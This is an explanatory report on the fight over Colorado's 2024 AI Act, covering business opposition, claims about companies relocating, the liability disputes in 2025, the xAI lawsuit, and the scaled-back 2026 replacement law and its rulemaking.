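The letter never mentions the Act. Axios' *Colorado leaders warn of a "deteriorating" business climate* reported that the signatories were specifically concerned about pending restrictions on AI, but the letter discusses AI only as a technology that is transforming the economy. The Colorado Sun explained the connection by saying that many of the signatories also opposed the Act. Their nine requests include a 20-year innovation strategy, faster permits for housing, and more civil political debate. They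 also ask the state to assess which "structural, regulatory, legislative, and rhetorical factors" are making Colorado less attractive, which suggests they were not sure that the AI law was the main cause. The letter is good evidence that many business leaders were worried about Colorado, but it provides only weak evidence about the Act's effects.

Polis, one of the people to whom the letter was addressed, signed it himself.

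### The Colorado Chamber's list of 98 cases

The Colorado Chamber Foundation, the state chamber's research arm, published a report in the same week. Its staff searched news stories, company press releases, securities filings and layoff notices for businesses that had left Colorado, expanded elsewhere or considered the state and chosen another. They found 98 cases since 2019, involving more than 13,600 jobs, according to the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *New Report Tracks Colorado Company Relocations, Lost Opportunities to Other States* (2026). They also calculated that Colorado had lost 34 more public company headquarters than it had gained since 2022. The foundation acknowledged that the list was incomplete and that companies do not always explain their decisions.

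The Colorado Sun opinion piece *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* claimed that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *2025 Relocations Tracker* showed the Act had helped cause a "tech-exodus". But none of the entries in the tracker's company-by-company list gives the AI law as a reason. Five headquarters left in 2025 because of mergers or acquisitions. Three Nebraska power districts ended their business in Colorado over regulatory costs and electricity rates, and a developer complained about building rules. The closest complaint came from Desert Harvest, a company with 15 jobs that blamed "new laws" without naming them.

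The destinations do not fit the theory well either. Texas gained the most companies, with 21, but California came second with 10, and a company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to move there.

The timing gives opponents slightly more support. Summit Daily's *Nearly 100 Colorado businesses have left or scaled back operations since 2019* reported that the annual count fell from 14 in 2019 to six in 2022, then rose to 27 in 2025. But the increase began before the Act, and eight of the 22 entries for 2024 date from January to April, before Polis signed it. Because the list was compiled largely from news stories, it may also be more likely to include recent departures than old ones.

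Some of the cases were not really departures. The largest, at 2,400 jobs, was the aircraft company Boom Supersonic's expansion in North Carolina, and the foundation itself recorded that Boom was keeping a presence in Colorado. The cheesemaker Leprino Foods was listed for 600 jobs in Texas, but The Colorado Sun found that its plant there replaced an aging one in California. The solar manufacturer Meyer Burger canceled a Colorado factory after a major customer went bankrupt.

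The state's economic development office countered that 160 companies using its main tax incentive since 2019 were expected to create nearly 43,000 jobs. Those jobs are projections, so they do not offset the losses the chamber cited.

### Startups that moved, and those that stayed

At least two AI companies are on the chamber's list. Arturo, which analyzes images of property for insurers, moved its headquarters to Utah in December 2024 with an estimated 60 jobs. Veritone, an AI software company, changed its headquarters to Irvine, California, in 2025 but kept some presence in Colorado. The list does not include a reason for either move. Both companies moved to states that had AI laws, though not ones like Colorado's.

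The startup accelerator Techstars' move to New York is poor evidence that the law drove companies away, even though its chief executive signed the 2024 letter. Techstars announced the move in February 2024, two months before Rodriguez introduced the bill, and said it wanted to be closer to funding and talent. It has since arranged to restart its Boulder program.

Other executives only threatened to leave. Boom's founder, Blake Scholl, said "We might leave", according to a PYMNTS summary of a Wall Street Journal story. State Representative Brianna Titone, who had co-sponsored the Act, called such threats "a scare tactic". Caruso, the most prominent critic, told The Colorado Sun that many of his allies did not want to leave and that he had no plans to.

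Venture funding would be a better test than individual stories. The Common Sense Institute ranked Colorado fifth among the states in 2024, the year the Act passed, but one year's ranking cannot show whether investors later pulled back. That would require comparing funding for Colorado's AI startups with funding for similar companies elsewhere, before and after May 2024.

Broader economic data are mixed. Colorado lost 11,700 jobs in 2025, its first annual decline since 2010 apart from the pandemic. But the University of Colorado Boulder's *BRD news* shows that new business filings were 25.5% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and 5.7% higher in the third. Filings count every kind of business, so they indicate little about AI startups. The business leaders the university surveyed before the third quarter most often blamed inflation and interest rates for their pessimism.

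### Rodriguez on innovation and differing state laws

On the Regulatory Oversight Podcast in January 2026, Rodriguez said that companies had made "the same argument" about a patchwork of state laws when they opposed state privacy laws. In his experience, companies usually followed the strictest state's rule everywhere. He cited cookie notices, which websites showed to people in Colorado before the state had a law on them.

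The comparison is useful because many states passed privacy laws and companies adapted. Rodriguez put the number of states at 27 or 28, while Palantir counted 20 in its annual report. His reply also weakens the relocation argument, since a company that follows Colorado's rules everywhere saves nothing by moving to Texas.

A large company may find one strict policy cheaper than several versions of a product, but a startup that applies Colorado's rules to all its customers has more work to do. Privacy laws were also easier to comply with because states copied one another. David Stauss, a lawyer who appeared on the podcast with Rodriguez, called their compatibility "quite miraculous" and said that legislators had formed the multistate AI group to repeat it. Connecticut's matching bill failed in 2024, so Colorado could not count on the same result.

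Rodriguez said he would welcome a federal law, preferably one that set minimum standards and let states add to them. He opposed a moratorium on state AI laws because he thought it would leave Congress with no incentive to act.

Rodriguez argued that the sponsors had tried not to stifle a new technology, pointing to the presumption of reasonable care and the defense for companies that fixed their own violations. In 2024 he had told Pluribus News that he wanted to balance innovation with consumer protection, and that "when both sides are feeling a bit of pain, you're in a good place". Unhappiness on both sides does not show that he had found the right balance, especially when the costs would have fallen disproportionately on small developers.

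Labor and consumer advocates argued that holding companies accountable would make people trust AI products more, PYMNTS reported. If so, the Act might have helped companies sell AI tools for sensitive decisions such as hiring and lending. The Common Sense Institute's estimates don't include this possible benefit, and the advocates had no measurements of it.

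## What did the opposition win, and how did Rodriguez respond?

Opponents won their first concession four weeks after Polis signed the Act. In a letter from the State of Colorado (2024), dated 13 June, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised to work on these changes:

- narrowing the definition of AI to the highest-risk systems
- regulating developers instead of small firms that use other companies' software
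- replacing advance disclosure with investigations by the attorney general after the fact
- turning the right of appeal into a right to complain to the attorney general.

They also said they were open to a delay. The letter did not bind the legislature, but they conceded a lot in it, because without advance disclosure or an appeal to the company, the Act would have added little to existing discrimination law.

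### The bill Rodriguez killed

Rodriguez introduced his revision, Senate Bill 25-318, in late April 2025, with little more than a week left in the session. It proposed widening exemptions, requiring fewer reports, and postponing the most costly duties until 2027, or later for smaller companies.

The Colorado Technology Association opposed it anyway. At the hearing on 5 May, its president, Brittany Morris Saunders, asked legislators to postpone the Act until the end of 2026, The Colorado Sun reported. Rodriguez had planned to delay the start only from 1 February to 14 April. He asked her, "Is this bill an improvement in the direction we're going?" She said her board had considered that question and would have asked for amendments instead of opposing the bill if it had thought the bill was an improvement. Rodriguez then asked the committee to shelve his own bill, which it did by 5 votes to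 2.

Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, a union federation, told the committee, "We gave industry 90% of what they wanted". She said the bill still failed because technology companies could not agree among themselves. Nobody showed how she got to 90%, and what industry didn't get included the long delay that Saunders wanted. But Forseth was right about the disagreement, since TechNet had asked to amend the bill while the Colorado Technology Association opposed it. Seth Sternberg, chief executive of the technology company Honor and a member of the state's AI task force, called the bill "a last minute, poorly executed patch". His complaint about timing was fair, because companies had only a week to study the bill.

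Rodriguez said he had made a good-faith effort to find a balance, and that "an industry that's never been regulated has fought this". Later that day, Polis, Weiser and several members of Colorado's congressional delegation asked legislators to delay the Act until January 2027. Simon reports in *Colorado’s AI Act* that a last attempt to delay it failed after Representative Brianna Titone filibustered. The bill's opponents had rejected it, so they now faced the original Act taking effect in nine months.

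### Who would pay a $100,000 judgment?

Polis gave the law's opponents another chance in August, when he called a special session mainly to close a budget gap. His order, printed in the Colorado Senate's *2025 Senate Journal* (2025), also asked legislators to address the "costly implementation" of the AI law. Rodriguez thought a short session was the wrong place for this, but he introduced Senate Bill 25B-004 to replace the law. The bill dropped the impact assessments and risk programs and relied on disclosure. Its first version would have required companies to send each person a list of the 20 personal characteristics that had most influenced the software's output. After critics called this unworkable, he changed the bill to require a more general description, provided on request.

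Unlike the 2024 Act, the bill also included joint and several liability. Suppose a court awards $100,000 to a job applicant because a screening tool discriminated against her, and finds the employer 70% at fault and the software developer 30%. In Colorado, each defendant normally pays only its own share, so the employer owes $70,000 and the developer $30,000. If the employer is bankrupt, the applicant collects only $30,000.

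Under joint and several liability, the applicant could collect the full $100,000 from the developer, which would then have to try to recover $70,000 from the employer. The developer, rather than the applicant, would bear the loss from the employer's bankruptcy. Likewise, if the developer were a failed startup, the employer could end up paying everything.

Rodriguez argued that an employer might know little about the software it had bought. According to TSS Colorado's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations*, he asked Adams Price, chairman of the Colorado Technology Association's board, whether a developer should be liable if its product caused harm when a customer used it unmodified and as intended. Price replied, "Someone should have liability. I don't think both should have liability." He said developers had no relationship with the people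 affected and could not see how customers used their systems.

Price's argument is weak in the case Rodriguez described, because the developer of an unmodified tool is best placed to test it. But this only shows that the developer should pay for its own share of the harm. Joint and several liability would also have made the developer responsible for the employer's share. Rachel Beck, executive director of the Colorado Chamber Foundation, said both developers and deployers wanted to be responsible for the parts they controlled.

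### The safe harbors

The liability section changed during the Senate debate on Sunday, 24 August, and then changed back. In the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004*, as introduced, a developer could avoid joint and several liability by proving that the customer had misused the system and that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent it. The developer also had to show either that it had not intended the misuse and could not have foreseen it, or that it had prohibited the misuse in its disclosures.

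Rodriguez's Sunday amendment removed these safe harbors. A developer would have shared liability if the customer used the system for its advertised purpose or in a way the developer could reasonably anticipate, or if the customer's own data had not materially altered the output. But the amendment covered only violations of Colorado's discrimination and consumer protection laws, while the original section covered violations of any law. Senators adopted the amendment, but Rodriguez withdrew it later in the debate to keep negotiating.

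The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), in the version that includes the changes from that day's debate, still contains the original safe harbors. Simon's statement that Rodriguez removed them is therefore true only of his amendment.

The safe harbors protected developers only against misuse. A developer whose customer used the tool as advertised had no protection in either version, so restoring the safe harbors did not satisfy companies that objected to paying an employer's share at all.

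### The deal that fell apart overnight

On Sunday night several legislators and lobbyists said they were close to an agreement, though Rodriguez told reporters "There's no deal yet", according to KUNC (2025). By Monday morning the potential deal was collapsing, mainly over liability. Rodriguez told the Senate that business, labor, schools and consumer groups had reached a compromise, but that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". Pagosa Daily Post's *Colorado Special Session Sends First Set of Bills to Governor* (2025) reports that he also said the industry would "rather return to SB24-205", the law it had spent more than a year opposing.

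Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, thanked Rodriguez for giving businesses more time "instead of pushing bad policy through a rushed special session process", according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025). She also said no other state had such a liability system.

Axios' *Big Tech wins in delay of Colorado's AI transparency bill* (2025), quoted by Simon, found that more than 100 companies and organizations had hired about 150 lobbyists to shape Rodriguez's bill. Amazon and large health care companies were among those that hired several. But the count does not separate opponents from supporters, and technology companies were not the only objectors. An official in the governor's technology office warned that the liability section could expose the state to lawsuits. TSS Colorado's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay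 implementation of Colorado AI law* reported that groups representing school boards and school executives welcomed a delay because they could not afford to comply by February. Rodriguez's account fits the liability dispute better than the wider opposition to the Act.

With his bill facing defeat, Rodriguez replaced its contents with a new start date of 30 June 2026 for the 2024 Act. The Senate passed the amended bill 32 to 2. In his floor speech he asked whether a company whose AI decides who gets hired, what tenants pay and who receives medical care should "ever be held to account". Titone removed her name from the bill in protest. The Colorado Sun (2025) quoted her as saying large technology companies "do not want compromise, they do not want any liability".

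Simon argued that the industry had not won, because every duty in the Act survived and its supporters had already offered a three-month delay. He was right that the duties survived, but he also predicted that industry would struggle to win major changes in 2026. The delay instead gave legislators time to replace the Act in May 2026, before its duties took effect, and left time for a federal lawsuit.

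### The working group and the xAI lawsuit

After the special session, Polis followed the Colorado Chamber's recommendation and convened a working group. Its members included Furman and Adam Fox, deputy director of the consumer group Colorado Consumer Health Initiative. The working group met largely in private for about six months and released a draft bill in March 2026. Fox later described concessions "on all sides" and warned legislators that careless changes could upset the compromise.

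In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 Act, and the US Justice Department joined the case. xAI claims that the Act violates developers' First Amendment right to free speech, according to TSS Colorado's *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups* (2026). Rodriguez said that the suit had no merit and that courts would find that states may regulate AI to protect their residents.

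Reports differ on how enforcement stopped. *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that Weiser agreed to suspend it. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order on 27 April. Both can be true, because a court can put an agreement between the parties into an order. Neither the agreement nor the order settled whether the Act was constitutional.

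The suspension mattered even after legislators agreed on a replacement, because the old law's start date was 30 June, six months before the new law takes over on 1 January 2027. The lawsuit was still under way on 8 October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

### What the 2026 Act changed

Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May 2026. Legislators sent it to Polis by 12 May, taking less than half as long as they had over the 2024 bill, which industry groups had called rushed. This time, business groups had helped write the text and had known most of it since March. Polis signed it on 14 May with Rodriguez and the other sponsors present (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*).

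The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, differs from the 2024 Act on most of the points in dispute.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for discrimination | Developers had to describe their bias testing, and larger deployers had to check each system every year | No requirement |
| Assessments | Larger deployers needed a risk program and yearly impact assessments | No requirement |
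| Notice before a decision | Direct notice to each person, with a description of the system | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation after a rejection | The main reasons, the system's contribution and the data used | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the system's role, with details of the system and types of data on request |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
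| Liability | State penalties, with no rule for dividing discrimination damages | State penalties, and damages divided by fault in discrimination cases |
| Right to cure | None, though some firms that fixed their own violations had a defense | 60 days if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible, until 2030 |

The Act also drops the general duty to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

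Startups that build AI tools gained the most. They no longer have to publish a statement about their systems or report discrimination risks to the attorney general. They must describe the categories of training data, but only "to the extent known", which addresses the complaint that a startup cannot document data held by the company whose model it uses.

Small deployers gained less. Many were already exempt from the assessments and risk programs, and the 2026 Act has no size exemption. Every employer that uses a covered screening tool must give notice, explain rejections, offer human review where commercially reasonable, and keep records for three years. These duties are lighter than before, and Liz Peetz, a Comcast vice president who took part in the negotiations, said companies of all sizes could manage them.

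Several industries got the exclusions they wanted. The Act excludes fraud prevention, which settles the bankers' complaint about declined cards. It exempts most health care organizations except in employment decisions, and treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's existing rules on algorithms. Legal services are no longer on the list of covered decisions. BSA had asked legislators to cover only eligibility, and it partly succeeded. A worse price or interest rate now counts only if it is likely to limit someone's access to the service or fundamentally alter it.

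Opponents did not get the exclusion TechNet had suggested for decisions that a human reviews. Under the new test, a system is covered if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The definition mentions ranking and scoring, so a résumé tool can still be covered when a recruiter makes the final choice.

The Act's liability rule is close to Beck's position. In the earlier example, the developer would owe $30,000 and the employer $70,000, unless existing law allowed the applicant to collect more from either. The developer would owe nothing under this section if the employer had used the tool in a way the developer never intended, marketed or contracted for. But the Act voids contract clauses that shift liability for a company's own discriminatory acts onto its business partner. A large vendor therefore cannot use its standard contract to make a small employer pay the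 vendor's share.

The right to cure was one of the few points on which Rodriguez toughened the working group's draft. The draft allowed up to 90 days to cure a violation, and he called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". He cut the period to 60 days and had it expire in 2030. The attorney general can skip it for knowing or repeated violations. Even so, opponents regained the 60-day cure period they had lost in 2024.

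### "I am not happy with that"

Rodriguez presented the new bill to a Senate committee on 5 May. "It's not as comprehensive, and I am not happy with that", he said. He blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent to influence AI policy, and joked that it could have paid for a new wing of the Capitol.

He gave no total, but the Axios count of lobbyists supports the claim that companies spent heavily. Money was only one source of pressure. Polis and Weiser had wanted changes since June 2024, and schools and hospitals had their own objections. Rodriguez also told the committee that the Trump administration had "decided to go a different direction" on AI. That seems to conflict with his statement, in a Colorado Chamber podcast interview reported by TSS Colorado, that he had not designed the bill to meet federal concerns.

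In the same interview he was more positive. The bill had "a lot less rigorous requirements", he said, "but I think it still gets at some of the basic goals." He had wanted developers to test their algorithms for discrimination, but thought the liability section would encourage them to anyway. It may, since a developer that expects to pay its share of damages has a reason to look for bias. But that incentive depends on people suing and proving discrimination, and the Act no longer requires companies to produce the assessments that might help reveal it.

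Rodriguez's descriptions of the bill varied with the audience. He told the committee that it was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements", although it requires notices, corrections and human review. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, he said that people "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". The Act does not clearly give them that information. A rejected applicant can learn what role the software played and what types of data it used, but the text no longer requires the employer to give its main reasons.

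After the bill passed, Rodriguez said of the result, "Everybody lost and everybody won," according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026).

### The fight over the rules

The 2026 Act requires Attorney General Weiser to adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027. He may also clarify how much an AI output must matter before the Act applies. At the May hearing, critics asked legislators to let individuals sue, citing the limited resources of his office, according to Reed Smith (2026). Legislators refused, and gave his department $46,190 for the first year, which covers less than half of one full-time position.

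Weiser's office published an interim draft of the rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Technology, banking and other business groups asked for more time and warned of conflicts with existing laws, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which made the most detailed request, asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) for obligations under the rules to begin at least twelve months after the final version is published. Failing that, it wanted a grace period or staged deadlines. It also asked for a published estimate of compliance costs.

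Weiser had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that this offer would not bind later enforcement decisions. That is a reasonable concern for a company that may see the final rules only weeks before they apply, although the 60-day right to cure should reduce the risk for honest mistakes.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing.

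The start date was still 1 January on 20 November, when Zweifel-Keegan (2026) told privacy professionals in *A view from DC* to prepare for it. In early December there was still no public sign that Weiser had issued final rules.
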